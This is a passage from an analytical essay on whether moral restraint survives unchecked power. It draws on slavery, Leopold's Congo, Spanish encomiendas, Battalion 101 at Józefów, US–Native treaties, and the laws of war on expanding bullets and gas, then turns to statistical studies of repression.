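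Fear of revolt can also make the strong harsher. After Nat Turner led a slave revolt in Virginia in 1831, southern legislatures tightened the rules on slaves' meetings, preaching and schooling. Elsewhere in the *Notes*, Jefferson predicted that black and white people living together in freedom would fight until one race exterminated the other, and so argued for sending freed slaves away. A master who might lose his power has a reason to treat the weak well only if he thinks repression can't prevent the loss.

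Douglass did find that concern for what neighbours thought often restrained owners. He wrote in the *Narrative* that a city slave was almost free compared with a slave on a plantation, and ate better, because neighbours could hear the screams and few owners wanted a reputation for cruelty. Slavery was legal in both places, and the owners presumably held much the same opinions about it. City owners may also have taken more care because slaves could escape more easily from a port, as Douglass eventually did. But Mrs Hamilton, who lived directly across the street from the Aulds, sat all day with a cowskin whip beside her chair and lashed two young women as they passed. She fed them so little that Douglass saw the younger one, a girl of about fourteen, fighting pigs for scraps. The neighbours' opinion didn't restrain her, either because they said nothing or because she didn't care what they thought.

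### One king, two countries

Leopold II was king of Belgium from 1865 to 1909, with considerable influence under the constitution but an elected parliament to limit his power. From 1885 to 1908 he also personally owned the Congo Free State, which was more than seventy times the size of Belgium and had no parliament to limit him. Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, calls this a nearly perfect natural experiment because the same man ruled both countries at the same time.

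In Belgium, Leopold backed a large public works programme in 1886 to relieve unemployment. Three years later he supported a law that kept children under twelve out of work and limited older children to twelve hours a day. In the Congo, which he never visited, his agents set rubber quotas and enforced them through the Force Publique, an army whose men earned low wages plus commissions on what they delivered. Its soldiers flogged and killed people and cut off hands.

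Bueno de Mesquita explains the difference between Leopold's rule in Belgium and in the Congo by the number of people whose support a ruler needs to stay in office. When the number is large, the ruler can't bribe everyone and has to offer things that all can share, such as roads and schools. When it is small, he can pay his supporters privately and keep the rest of the money. Leopold needed the support of many people in Belgium, but in the Congo he needed only the men with guns, whom he paid with the proceeds from rubber.

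Leopold supported protection for Belgian children while his soldiers were terrorising Congolese ones. This makes it unlikely that power corrupted him simply by spoiling his character over time, which could explain why he got worse but not why he treated the two groups differently in the same period. The simplest explanation is that he faced accountability in Belgium, where he had complained openly that the constitution tied his hands, and none in the Congo. He may also have thought that the rules protected Belgians but not Africans. The comparison can't separate these explanations because both differences applied at once.

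For that reason "nearly perfect" is too generous. Belgians lived near the king and could riot in his cities, and ministers and members of parliament had a large part in the reforms. The Congolese were far away, and wild rubber grew in their forests just as world demand for it began to rise. Bueno de Mesquita tries to rule out race as the explanation by comparing Leopold with Mobutu Sese Seko, who took power in the Congo in 1965. Mobutu was of the same race as his subjects, relied on a similarly small circle, and also robbed and killed on a large scale. The comparison is good evidence that a ruler doesn't need to be racist to plunder the Congo, but it doesn't show that racism made no difference in the 1890s. By Bueno de Mesquita's own figures, Leopold was responsible for millions of deaths and Mobutu for hundreds of thousands.

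Leopold's character matters less once we look at how his system worked in the Congo. In 1903 the British government sent its consul, Roger Casement, up the river to investigate, and he published his findings the next year as the *Report of the British Consul, Roger Casement*. He had visited several of the same places before. At Irebu, where scores of men had paddled out in 1887 to invite him to stay, he found a training camp for 800 recruits and no village. Lukolela's population had fallen from about 5,000 to fewer than 600, and Bolobo's from some 40,000 in the early days of European rule to 7,000 or 8,000. A boy of eleven or twelve, whose right hand had been cut off by soldiers, told Casement that he had lain still while they did it because he thought they would kill him if he moved.

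Most of the people Casement describes were trying to meet a quota. The village chief at Ikoko threatened to have six young men tied up after Casement hired them as woodcutters. The chief owed the government 600 rations of fish a week, and officials had flogged him more than once for falling short. One official told Casement he had stopped flogging villagers for missing food and now locked up one man for every ten missing rations. A soldier posted in another village said the rubber tax had made life impossible in his own home, so he preferred "to be with the hunters rather than with the hunted". These men could all hurt the people below them but had no say over the quota.

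The motive for the quotas was greed. At Montaka, a lakeside town, about 150 householders spent much of the year collecting gum-copal, a tree resin. Casement valued their yearly output at about £364 and calculated that the government paid them roughly £10 for it, or one shilling and fourpence each, the price of a chicken.

The rules against this were still in print. Instructions from 1896 required officials to pay at least what the labour was worth and an inspector to check, but Casement found that they had long since stopped having any effect. Late in 1900 an officer took soldiers through fourteen small villages that had been slow to hand over goats and fowls, and the soldiers killed sixteen people, including a five-year-old boy. The inspector at Léopoldville deplored the killings and sent a commissioner with compensation, which the government apparently recovered from the officer as a fine.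 The officer stayed in charge for some time. Fear of punishment no longer restrained men like him. Distance weakened restraint both on Leopold, who never saw the victims, and on officers, because the superiors who might have punished them hardly ever saw them at work.

Casement later founded the Congo Reform Association with Edmund Morel, in 1904, according to the Zinn Education Project's *This Day in History*, but he was more cautious during the journey itself. He refused to believe the first refugees he questioned until others confirmed their stories, and he praised the government for suppressing the open slave trade.

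The number of deaths is much less certain than the cruelty. Bueno de Mesquita writes that as many as ten million may have been killed. The historian Adam Hochschild, whose book made that figure famous, was estimating the population loss from all causes, including disease, hunger and a fall in births. Nobody had counted the Congolese in 1885, so every total depends on a guess about the starting number, and some demographers estimate a few million or fewer. Casement listed sleeping sickness, smallpox and flight to the French bank of the river among the reasons for the empty villages. But around Lake Mantumba, where he thought 60 or 70 per cent of the people had gone, he mainly blamed forced rubber collection. The government had since dropped the rubber tax there, and people who had fled across the river told him that this was why they were coming home.

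### One rule at home, another overseas

Unlike Leopold, who ruled from Brussels, the Spaniards who took the Caribbean went there themselves. Most had lived in Castile as ordinary subjects, with priests, courts and neighbours. In the Indies the Crown granted many of them an *encomienda*, the right to the labour or tribute of a group of native people in return for protecting them and teaching them Christianity. Settlers on Hispaniola used these grants to work people to death in the gold mines.

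The Spanish conquerors of the Americas tried to appear to be in the right, which the Athenians at Melos did not. From 1513, Spanish commanders were supposed to read out the *Requerimiento* ("requirement") before they attacked. It told listeners that a pope had given their lands to the Spanish monarchs and asked them to submit. It warned that if they refused, the Spaniards would enslave them with their wives and children, and the deaths would be their own fault. Commanders read it in Spanish to people who knew no Spanish, and sometimes to empty villages. Bartolomé de las Casas, a Dominican friar and the settlers' best-known critic, wrote about the document that he didn't know whether to laugh or cry.

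A man with no scruples about unjust war would hardly have bothered with the reading. So the settlers still held the rule in some form after the crossing, but following it now required no sacrifice, and nobody on the other side was in a position to tell them they had broken it.

Las Casas had been a settler himself. He reached Hispaniola in 1502, later went to Cuba as a chaplain with the conquerors, and held an encomienda. By his own account, he treated his labourers kindly but sent them to the mines as the other settlers did. In December 1511 a friar, Antonio de Montesinos, asked a congregation of settlers whether the people they were working to death were not men too. The settlers demanded a retraction, but Montesinos refused. Las Casas kept his labourers for more than two years after that. Then in 1514, while preparing a sermon, he read a Bible passage about robbing the poor of their bread,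 and he gave his labourers up.

Nobody forced Bartolomé de las Casas to give up his encomienda, and he could have gone on profiting from it. His case is the reverse of Sophia Auld's, since he had grown used to the power and then recovered a moral feeling that it had dulled. For a long time, though, his objection covered only the islanders. He soon proposed importing African slaves to spare them, and only much later wrote that enslaving Africans was just as wrong.

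In 1542 he and other critics persuaded Charles V to issue the New Laws. These banned the enslavement of native people and tried to stop encomiendas from passing to the holders' heirs, according to American History Central's *New Laws of the Indies*. The Crown also had a political motive. The introduction to the Internet Modern History Sourcebook's *The New Laws of the Indies, 1542* describes a struggle between settlers who wanted feudal estates and royal officials who wanted to keep power in the king's hands. In Peru, settlers led by Gonzalo Pizarro rebelled and killed the viceroy who was trying to enforce the laws. Charles withdrew the ban on inheritance. A later envoy defeated Pizarro and had him executed, but the encomienda continued. Although the king was far more powerful than the settlers within Spain, his viceroy in Peru, months away by sea, was weaker than they were.

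Las Casas wrote that Hispaniola had once held more than three million people and that barely two hundred were left. He was pleading a case at court, and Spain's enemies reprinted his account for generations. Modern estimates of the island's original population run from under 100,000 to several million, so the size of the loss is just as uncertain. But when officials shared out the labourers in 1514, they could find only about 26,000. The first recorded smallpox epidemic there came four years later, so smallpox can't have caused that early collapse. On the mainland, though, epidemics probably killed far more people than the Spaniards did.

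In 1788 Edmund Burke gave the settlers' way of thinking a name, "geographical morality", meaning that a man's duties depend on his latitude. Burke, a member of Parliament, was leading the case for impeaching Warren Hastings, who had governed Bengal for the East India Company until 1785. His opening speech (in *Burke's Writings and Speeches, Volume the Ninth*) accused Hastings and his defenders of this morality. He compared it to the mock baptism that sailors hold on crossing the equator, as if there were a similar rite "by which they unbaptize themselves of all that they learned in Europe" (text hosted by LitRes). Hastings had argued that rulers in India had always held arbitrary power and that he had merely inherited it. Burke replied that nobody could hold such power or give it to anyone else.

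In Burke's account, the officials narrowed the scope of the rule and defended the change as a principle. He did not think they had been bad men to begin with. In an earlier speech, from 1783, he had said that the boys Britain sent to India were no worse than the ones it was whipping at school. He thought they got power too young, could make a great deal of money, and had nobody near enough to correct them. He had no figures to support this, though economists have since tested similar claims on the careers of colonial officials. The young men who risked fever in India for the chance of a fortune may well have already differed from those who took desk jobs in London.

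Hastings is a weak example of corruption. The House of Lords acquitted him in 1795 after a seven-year trial, and he had taken money from Indian rulers largely to pay for the Company's wars. Burke's motives came under suspicion too. *Memoirs of Warren Hastings* claims that he pressed on against his associates' advice because he felt his own character was at stake. Burke's speech is better evidence of how officials justified themselves than of what Hastings did.

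### Who gets remembered

All these cases are famous because they were shocking. A mistress who kept teaching her slave to read, or an official who paid villagers properly for their resin, would probably have left no trace and certainly caused no scandal. Campaigners also chose their examples to bring an institution down, as British abolitionists did with the slave trade. And the people who went to the Congo, Peru or Bengal had mostly chosen to go, often for money. So the cases show that decent people can change for the worse, and Douglass gives some idea of how that looked up close, but we can't estimate from them whether it happens to one person in ten or nine in ten.

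To tell whether moral constraints survive unchecked power, a historian would need people who hadn't asked for the power, a full count of them, and some record of who refused to use it. Christopher Browning found something close to this in German court files.

### Five hundred policemen

Reserve Police Battalion 101 came from Hamburg and had about 500 men. The rank and file of such units were drafted civilians whom the army considered too old for the front (Browning, 1991). Early on 13 July 1942, outside the Polish village of Józefów, the battalion's commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told his men to round up the village's Jews, set aside the men who could work, and shoot the women, children and elderly. He then said that any of the older men in the battalion who did not feel up to it could step out.

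One man, Otto-Julius Schimke, came forward. According to LitCharts' *Ordinary Men*, a study guide that quotes Browning's book, his captain began to berate him and Trapp cut the captain off. Ten or twelve others then handed in their rifles. Together they made up between 2 and 3 per cent of the battalion, though the men had only moments to think. The battalion shot about 1,500 people that day, and as the day went on, more men asked to stop, hid, or found something else to do. In *Ordinary Men* (1992, excerpted in *The Montréal Review* in 2024), Browning estimates that perhaps 10 per cent of the men, and certainly no more than 20 per cent, did not become killers.

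Unlike Leopold, these men had power over almost nothing except their victims. Their case is especially useful because Trapp's offer weakened the usual excuse, that they would have been punished for refusing. In decades of postwar trials, defence lawyers could not document a single case in which the authorities had severely punished a German for refusing to kill unarmed civilians. Some of the men may still have feared punishment, but they had much less reason to after Trapp's offer.

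Browning considers the other explanations, including racism, obedience, careerism, indoctrination and the brutalising effect of war, and accepts none without qualification. Most of these men had seen no fighting in that war before Józefów, so brutality was more a result of the killing than a cause. The catalogue description of Browning's *Ordinary men* singles out careerism and peer pressure. A man who stepped out left a horrible job to his comrades. Those who did generally said they were too weak for it, and hardly any said the killing was wrong, which would have been a reproach to everyone who stayed. The group disapproval that kept bullies in check in Boehm's foraging bands fell, in this battalion, on the man who wouldn't shoot.

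Daniel Goldhagen used the same court files in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) but argued that the men killed because they, like most Germans of the time, believed that Jews deserved to die. He pointed to cruelties that no order had required. On his view, the men didn't abandon a moral constraint at Józefów, because their rule against murder had stopped covering Jews long before. Browning replied that the battalion also contained a few men from Luxembourg, who had grown up outside Germany, and that the testimony gives no sign that they behaved differently. That evidence is weak, because it rests on about fourteen men and on what the witnesses didn't mention. Many policemen were sick and shaken that evening, which counts against Goldhagen's view, although someone can be revolted by blood without thinking that he has done wrong. Most likely both explanations apply, and contempt for Jews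 made the order thinkable while loyalty to comrades kept men who hated the shooting from stopping.

The men's statements to investigators also need to be read with care. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum (USHMM) records that Hamburg prosecutors began to investigate the battalion only in 1962. Fourteen men stood trial in 1967, and five received prison terms of five to eight years, which the courts later reduced. Under West German law, a motive of racial hatred helped to classify a killing as murder, so suspects had good reason not to mention it. They also had good reason to say that they had slipped away from the shooting. If some said this falsely, the share of men who refused was lower than it appears.

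After Józefów, the battalion shot at least 38,000 people and forced some 45,000 more onto trains to the Treblinka death camp. Its commanders made the killing easier for the men by issuing alcohol and, for a time, leaving much of the shooting to auxiliaries from other units. When the policemen had to shoot again themselves, most of them found it less upsetting than the first time, and some had begun to volunteer. A minority still avoided taking part, and Trapp's officers mostly let them.

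## Treaties, battles and laws of war as the balance of power shifted

Dealings between the United States and Native American nations can show how conduct changes as power grows. The Józefów case can't, because the policemen had complete power over their victims from the moment they arrived. The United States and Native nations began dealing with each other when neither side could easily defeat the other, and they continued for more than a century, repeatedly putting their agreements in writing.

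In 1792 Thomas Jefferson, then Secretary of State, wrote to a frontier judge about settlers who were occupying Native land. He said an Indian war was "too serious a thing to risk" for a few intruders, and that the government would prefer to send soldiers against the settlers, which was "more just and less expensive". Justice and expense both favored acting against the settlers, so the letter doesn't show which one restrained him. By 1803 he was president, and expense had become a weaker reason for restraint. He wrote to William Henry Harrison, governor of the Indiana Territory, that Native Americans must see "we have only to shut our hand to crush them", and that American generosity came purely from humanity. In the same letter he recommended letting their leading men run up debts at government trading posts, so that they would have to sell land to pay.

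### Six hundred agreements

The political scientist Arthur Spirling looked for the same change in the agreements themselves. For *U.S. treaty making with American Indians* (2012), he digitised almost 600 of them from 1784 to 1911, including some that the Senate rejected. He used a computer to compare the texts by counting the short strings of characters they shared, which preserves some of the word order that a word count loses. A statistical technique then found the single dimension along which the texts differed most. Spirling interpreted this dimension afterwards, using the vocabulary at each end and a few treaties that historians already regarded as typical. He concluded that it ran from mild to harsh, with the harsher agreements demanding more land and resources.

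In 1871 Congress took away the president's power to make treaties with Native nations, which gave the House of Representatives a say in later agreements. Spirling wanted to know whether this reform had made any difference. In a summary for the journal, *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, he reports little sign that terms changed in practice. They had worsened for Native nations in the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger and could drive harder bargains.

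From this he concludes that particular institutions matter little to a weaker party facing overwhelming power, but his test doesn't support so broad a claim. The House and the Senate both answered to American voters, and Native nations had no vote for either, so the reform replaced one set of negotiators unaccountable to them with another. The reform may also have resulted from American strength. *Becoming Nations Again* argues that the House could end treaty-making because the federal government had grown so much stronger. Giving Native nations a veto, or a court that could enforce its judgments, would have been a much better test.

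The timing does fit a change in relative power. In the Encyclopedia of the Great Plains' *Treaties*, David Wishart writes that the United States first signed treaties of peace and friendship because it couldn't defeat the Native nations, and that the balance of power shifted against them after 1812. The War of 1812 broke the main alliances of Native nations east of the Mississippi, and when it ended, those nations also lost British support. Treaty terms worsened within about a decade. The official rule hardly changed in the meantime. In 1816 the Secretary of War was still reminding commanders that settling on the land of friendly nations was illegal.

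Settlers' demand for land is a rival explanation. Spirling's scale would move towards "harsh" if Americans simply wanted more land, and Native nations were more likely to lose land once settlers had moved in beside them. But greater demand usually raises the price, and payments on the central and northern Plains averaged only ten cents an acre, according to the Encyclopedia, while from 1820 the government sold public land for at least $1.25 an acre. The government had to survey the land and wait for buyers, which explains some of the difference. A law of 1790 explains more of it, because it made the federal government the only lawful buyer, so a nation that disliked the offer couldn't look for a better one. That law can't explain the timing, because it was already thirty years old when terms worsened, but by the 1820s a nation also had much more to fear if it refused to sell.

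Demand for land helps explain which nations suffered most. By 1838 officials were pressing Native communities in Michigan to move west, but only 651 of roughly 8,000 people went. The United States was as strong in Michigan as in Georgia, but it had less reason to use its strength in Michigan because fewer farmers wanted the land.

Spirling's method measures the wording of treaties, but mild terms don't protect the weaker side if the stronger side ignores them. In 1851 federal negotiators signed eighteen treaties with more than a hundred nations in California, which agreed to give up about 66 million acres and keep about 8.5 million. The Senate rejected the treaties and kept them secret, and those nations lost nearly all of the land without payment. Drafters also copied from recent treaties with neighbouring nations, so some of the change in wording may reflect habit. Neither problem makes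 it likely that terms were actually improving.

### Raid or trade

A growing gap in strength explains why the treaties got worse, but not why the two sides fought more often. As in the example of the grazing land, both sides lose less by making a deal than by fighting. In *Raid or Trade?*, the economists Anderson and McChesney (1994) tried to explain why fighting increased anyway.

In Anderson and McChesney's model, settlers and a Native nation claim the same land. Either can drop its claim, and if neither does, they can fight or make a deal. They fight only if something prevents a deal. The two sides may disagree about who would win, or one side may have nobody with the authority to make a deal that the rest will keep. Or the people who want the war may not be the ones who bear its risks and expense, which they argue became far more common with a standing army. Settlers who fought in a militia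 risked their own lives and left their own farms untended, but when they could call in the regular army, soldiers took the risk and taxpayers back east paid. Professional soldiers could also gain from a war that was a loss for the country as a whole.

To test this, Anderson and McChesney counted treaties and battles by decade. According to a summary by John Tierney of the *New York Times*, quoted in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties with Native nations far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties for the next thirty years. After the Civil War, the number of battles rose sharply and treaties ceased. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?* dates the end of the quiet period to about 1830, which suggests that fighting was already increasing in the 1830s, before battles outnumbered treaties.

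Accounts of the argument disagree about when the standing army arrived. Tierney dates it to the Mexican War of the 1840s, while Thomas DiLorenzo, in *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*, says it replaced the militias in 1865. The counts of battles and treaties fit Tierney's date better, because battles began to outnumber treaties some twenty years before 1865, though the number of battles rose most steeply after the Civil War. The disappearance of treaties after 1871 is weak evidence about anyone's willingness to bargain, because Congress had abolished them and similar agreements continued under another name.

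Both dates are too late if what matters is that someone other than the settlers was paying for the fighting. Ablavsky (2014) describes how Georgia ratified the Constitution to get federal help in its war with the Creeks, and Windisch (2018) dates the acceptance of a standing army to a disastrous defeat in the Ohio Country in 1791. So settlers had been passing some of the cost of frontier wars to the federal government for half a century before the Mexican War, while treaties still outnumbered battles. Anderson and McChesney could reasonably reply that the early army was too small to help most settlers much, but then the army's size matters more than whether its soldiers were professionals.

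The army's size alone doesn't explain the pattern either. The regular army shrank from about 57,000 men in 1867 to roughly half that in 1876, the year the Lakota and their allies killed George Custer and more than 200 of his men. Fighting still continued on a large scale. According to DiLorenzo, troops under Generals William Sherman and Philip Sheridan made more than a thousand attacks on Native villages. A review published by the Independent Institute says that Anderson later attributed the post-war rise in fighting to an army that needed someone to fight. Some officers surely wanted battles and promotion, but if the army's own needs had driven policy, it should have been better at protecting its budget.

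Texas Beyond History's *Combat Between the Army and Indians in Texas* classifies 77 engagements from 1848 to 1861 and 81 from 1866 to 1881, or about five a year in both periods. The share that came from pursuits fell from 44 per cent before the Civil War to 15 per cent afterwards, while the share that came from large expeditions rose from 8 to 32 per cent. This shift fits Anderson and McChesney's argument better than the number of battles does, although the classified fights are only 158 of the 219 that historians can document.

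The argument is weakest in claiming that settlers who did their own fighting would prefer peace. In California in the 1850s, vigilantes and volunteer militias killed thousands of Native people. DiLorenzo blames the federal army for violence in the West. He gives as a leading example the Sand Creek massacre of 1864, in which troops attacked Cheyenne and Arapaho villagers who were flying an American flag because the government had told them it would keep them safe. But most of the attackers were Colorado volunteers who had signed up for a hundred days, so they were much closer to a militia than to the professional soldiers in the theory.

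It still seems to have mattered that little of the burden of fighting fell on the settlers themselves. California paid its militias, Congress later repaid much of that money, and the government also paid the hundred-day men. By then the settlers were often attacking people who could do them little harm, so even fighting in person was no longer very dangerous.

Canada is a useful comparison, because it had no large army on its prairies. Between 1871 and 1877 it took most of that land through seven treaties, with little fighting. The terms were no more generous than those in the United States. Under the first two, Swampy Crees and Chippewas ceded 52,400 square miles in return for reserves, a school, farm tools, and $3 a head with another $3 a year. The bison were disappearing and the bands had few alternatives. So the lack of an army may have reduced the bloodshed, but it didn't improve the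 bargain. (Canada also had far fewer settlers waiting for land, which would have helped to keep the peace.)

Counting a treaty as peaceful trade also makes the early decades look gentler than they were. The removal of the Cherokees, for example, appears in a table of treaties and battles as one treaty and no battles. In 1835 a small group of Cherokees signed away the nation's remaining land in the East. The Cherokee government protested that the treaty was invalid, but in 1838 the army began forcing some 16,000 people west, and perhaps 4,000 died.

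New technology and racial doctrine probably made things worse later, but the dates suggest that neither started the change. Terms worsened in the 1820s, before repeating rifles existed and before railways reached the frontier. Contempt for Native Americans was common long before that, when the government was still signing treaties of friendship. Later, officials did use race to exclude people from the rules altogether. In 1862 General John Pope said he would treat the Sioux in Minnesota "by no means as people with whom treaties or compromises can be made". Eleven years earlier the Santee Sioux had sold the United States 24 million acres by treaty, for about six cents an acre, and DiLorenzo notes that the government had failed to pay them what it owed.

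### A bullet for some enemies

Some governments that made treaties with each other fought both strong and weak enemies. Their conduct toward the two can also be compared, because the text of the rule stayed the same.

In July 1899 a peace conference at The Hague adopted a declaration against bullets that "expand or flatten easily in the human body". The best-known bullets of this kind came from the British arsenal at Dum Dum, near Calcutta. British officers on India's North-West Frontier had complained that the army's new, narrower bullet went straight through men without stopping them. The Dum Dum bullet made a much larger wound.

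The declaration bound its signatories only in wars against one another, and it stopped applying if a state that hadn't signed joined either side. Many treaties of the time had clauses like this, so the clause doesn't show that its drafters had colonies in mind. The conference also included China, Japan, Persia, Siam and the Ottoman Empire, so the declaration didn't simply separate white people from everyone else. But peoples under colonial rule couldn't sign it, and it didn't protect them.

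Sir John Ardagh, one of the British delegates, said he wanted to use expanding bullets against some enemies. He told the conference that a wounded civilised soldier goes off to the ambulance, but a "savage" keeps coming after two or three wounds and cuts off your head before anyone can explain that he is violating the decisions of the Hague Conference. A Russian delegate, Arthur Raffalovich, answered that both were men and deserved the same treatment. Ardagh did have a military argument, since a man charging with a sword has to be stopped before he arrives. That argument applied to anyone who charged, but Ardagh applied it only to "savages". Britain didn't sign the declaration banning the bullets until 1907.

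Britain faced the same choice in its next war, this time against white opponents. When fighting broke out in South Africa that October, the British army had expanding ammunition there but decided not to use it against the Boers, the Dutch-descended settlers of the two republics. No treaty required this, as neither Britain nor the republics had signed the declaration. Race probably influenced the decision, but there were other reasons for it. The Boers had modern rifles and could have used expanding bullets themselves, much of Europe sympathised with them, and the British ammunition had developed a dangerous fault in trials that summer.

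### Gas in Ethiopia

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war. Italy ratified it in 1928 and Ethiopia joined in 1935, so both sides had accepted the rule when Italy invaded that October, unlike in the colonial wars before 1914. In late December Italian aircraft began dropping mustard gas on Ethiopian troops, and later they sprayed it over wide areas, burning villagers and cattle as well as soldiers. The Ethiopians had no gas to use in return, hardly any aircraft and very few masks.

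Mussolini authorised the use of gas in October, and the first gas attacks came a few days before Ethiopians killed a captured Italian airman. Italy nonetheless later cited that killing, and the Ethiopians' use of expanding bullets, in its defence. The League of Nations imposed economic sanctions on Italy for the invasion but excluded oil, and it lifted the sanctions in 1936.

Four years later Italy was at war with Britain, which also had gas, and Italy didn't use it. Apart from a few small or disputed incidents, the other European powers didn't use gas against one another's armies either, although they had large stocks and Germany had developed nerve agents that its enemies lacked. The German state did use gas to murder enormous numbers of prisoners, who couldn't retaliate. Japan used gas many times against Chinese armies that couldn't respond with gas, but hardly at all against the Americans,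 who had promised to retaliate.

Moral scruples among the European leaders may have helped, but Winston Churchill had few about using gas. In July 1944, with German flying bombs falling on London, he asked his chiefs of staff to consider using it on Germany and told them it was "absurd to consider morality on this topic". They advised against it, partly because Germany would retaliate and they thought gas wouldn't be decisive.

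Gas was also more useful against Ethiopians. Soldiers without masks, many of them barefoot, suffered terribly from it, while trained European troops could partly protect themselves. So even a general who did not fear retaliation would have had more reason to use gas in Ethiopia than in France. This makes it hard to say how much of the restraint in Europe came from fear of retaliation and how much from the weapon's limited value there, both of which depended on the enemy's strength.

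Racial contempt probably made it easier for Mussolini to use gas in Ethiopia, but it can't have been necessary, because Europeans had gassed one another on a huge scale in the First World War. That war also shows that equal strength doesn't guarantee restraint, since each side hoped to gain something before the other caught up. The United States didn't use nuclear weapons during its monopoly after 1945, so safety from retaliation in kind doesn't always lead a country to use a terrible weapon.

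### Do the laws of war restrain anyone?

James Morrow tested for reciprocity in a much larger set of cases in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007). He coded how well each side in twentieth-century wars between states kept the rules on nine subjects, including gas, prisoners of war, aerial bombing and the treatment of civilians. The better one side behaved, the better the other tended to behave, and this link was stronger when both had ratified the relevant treaty. Democracies also kept the rules better when they had ratified them, but ratification made no comparable difference to other governments' compliance.

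A bitter war could make both sides behave badly without either copying the other, so retaliation may not explain the whole link. The effect of joint ratification is harder to explain this way. It suggests that treaties help because both sides then know what counts as a breach and what to expect afterwards. If so, a treaty helps a country much less when it can't respond to a breach, as Ethiopia found. The result for democracies is more encouraging, because their governments may be keeping a promise for its own sake. They may also keep it because voters, courts and newspapers at home can hold them to it, rather than because they fear the enemy.

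Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco reached a bleaker conclusion in *Covenants without the Sword* (2006). They studied the deliberate killing of civilians in all wars between states from 1900 to 2003 and found no evidence that governments that had signed the Hague or Geneva conventions killed fewer than those that hadn't. The same was true of democracies that had signed, and of wars in which both sides had. Governments killed more civilians when they thought it would help them win, as in long wars, wars of attrition, wars against guerrillas and wars of conquest.

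These results conflict less than they seem to, because Morrow covers nine subjects and Valentino and colleagues cover only the treatment of civilians, whom reciprocity protects least. An army that mistreats prisoners risks retaliation against its own men in enemy camps, but one that kills villagers in occupied territory often has nothing similar to fear, because the enemy can't reach its villages. Neither study can show how the same governments would have behaved without the conventions.

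Valentino and colleagues also found that ethnic and religious differences between the two sides didn't explain how many civilians died. That counts against racial doctrine as a general explanation of atrocities. But they studied only wars between states. Most colonial wars were against people whom European governments didn't recognise as having a state, in good part because of ideas about race and civilisation. For example, when the German general Lothar von Trotha ordered his men in South West Africa in 1904 to shoot any Herero they found inside the colony, he was in legal terms putting down a rebellion.

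## Statistical studies of rulers and officials with and without oversight

Most of the people governments have killed outside battle were, like the Herero, living under the government that killed them. In *Death by Government* (1994), the American political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments murdered about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, excluding soldiers killed in battle. He attributed about 138 million of these deaths to totalitarian governments, 28 million to other authoritarian ones and 2 million to democracies. He rewrote Acton to say that power kills, and absolute power kills absolutely. In a 1995 article, he reported that how democratic or totalitarian a government was predicted its killing better than the country's ethnic divisions, culture or poverty did.

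Rummel's totals are probably far too high. For each episode he collected other people's published estimates and chose a figure between the highest and lowest, so a wild guess could move his number as much as a careful count. The historian Tomislav Dulić checked the figures for Yugoslavia in 2004 and found them badly inflated, partly because Rummel had trusted émigré writers. The Soviet figure matters more, and Rummel put it at about 62 million deaths, including some 39 million in labour camps. Camp records that historians read after 1991 show fewer than 2 million deaths in the camps. The records are incomplete, because commandants sometimes released prisoners who were about to die, but they are very unlikely to be wrong by a factor of twenty.

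This weakens his totals more than his comparison between kinds of government. Even if we cut the Soviet figure by two thirds, totalitarian governments killed nearly fifty times as many people as democracies. Most of the democracies' 2 million victims were foreigners with no vote in the countries that killed them, such as civilians who died in Allied bombing.

A more serious problem for the slogan is that most dictators who faced little restraint did not commit mass murder. By Rummel's count, four regimes (the Soviet Union, Communist China, Nazi Germany and Nationalist China) killed 128 million of the 169 million victims. Barbara Harff's *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (2003) avoids the disputed totals by counting episodes instead of deaths. Of the 126 civil wars and collapses of government she studied between 1955 and 1997, 35 led to genocide or political mass murder. The risk was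 about three and a half times as high under autocracies as under democracies, and about two and a half times as high where the ruling group held an ideology that excluded some of the population. So mass killing was more likely when rulers lacked restraint, and also when they took a narrow view of whom the rules protected.

### How much oversight is enough

*Democracy and the Violation of Human Rights* (Christian Davenport and David Armstrong, 2004) tested whether repression falls steadily as democratic oversight increases, using data on 147 countries from 1976 to 1996 and methods that did not assume a straight-line relationship. Below about 8 on a democracy scale from 0 to 10, moving up a step made no detectable difference to how much a government killed, tortured and imprisoned its opponents. From about 8, repression fell with each further step.

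This makes sense if what matters is whether anyone can remove the ruler. A dictator who allows a parliament that can't dismiss him, or holds elections he can't lose, has given up very little power. Bueno de Mesquita, who studied Leopold's two countries, reached a similar conclusion with other colleagues in 2005. They broke democracy into its parts and found that real competition between parties reduced abuses more than the other parts did.

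These results are partly circular, because the people who score countries for democracy mark them down when the government suppresses the opposition. Countries near the top of the scale also tend to be richer and more peaceful. Researchers adjust for income and war, but they can't adjust for everything that makes a country both democratic and less repressive.

Dictators also differ in how much oversight they face. Some answer to a party committee or a group of generals who could replace them, while others have packed the committee with relatives and taken personal command of the secret police. In *Personalization of Power and Repression in Dictatorships*, Erica Frantz and colleagues (2020) measured this difference year by year within regimes and found that repression rose as power became more personal. Comparing a regime with itself removes many of the differences that complicate comparisons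 between countries. But repression may also help produce personal power, because a leader who wants to get rid of his colleagues may first have to arrest them and frighten their supporters. The generals who restrain a leader have no particular reason to care about the public, and may act only because they fear that they will be next.

### Governors with friends in London

A British colonial governor had great power over people who couldn't vote him out. He answered to the minister in charge of the Colonial Office in London, who could punish or reward him. Xu (2018), in *The Costs of Patronage*, combined personnel and public finance records from 1854 to 1966 to see how governors behaved when that minister was a friend.

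Ministers changed more often than governors did, so a governor could gain or lose a connection to the minister without doing anything himself. Xu's *The Costs of Patronage* (2017 draft) uses these changes to study the effects of patronage. It treats two men as connected if, for example, they shared ancestors or had been to the same school. While ministers still handed out posts at their own discretion, connected governors were more likely to move to colonies that paid better, and their salary advantage was roughly 10 per cent. They also granted more tax exemptions, invested less and raised a few per cent less revenue. Both the salary advantage and the poor performance disappeared once Britain abolished patronage appointments.

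Xu compares each governor with himself, so the result can't be explained by worse men having more connections. It shows that officials' conduct, at least the effort they put into their work, gets worse when their overseer is indulgent and recovers when he isn't. It doesn't show that connected governors were crueller. Colonial subjects might have welcomed a lazy governor if they paid less tax as a result, though they wouldn't have benefited from a tax exemption for a mining company. Xu also reports, in a World Bank blog post, that countries that spent longer under connected governors before the reform have weaker tax systems today.

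Throughout these years, governors answered to the minister in London. If the minister wanted to exploit a colony, better oversight would only have made his governors more efficient at exploiting it.

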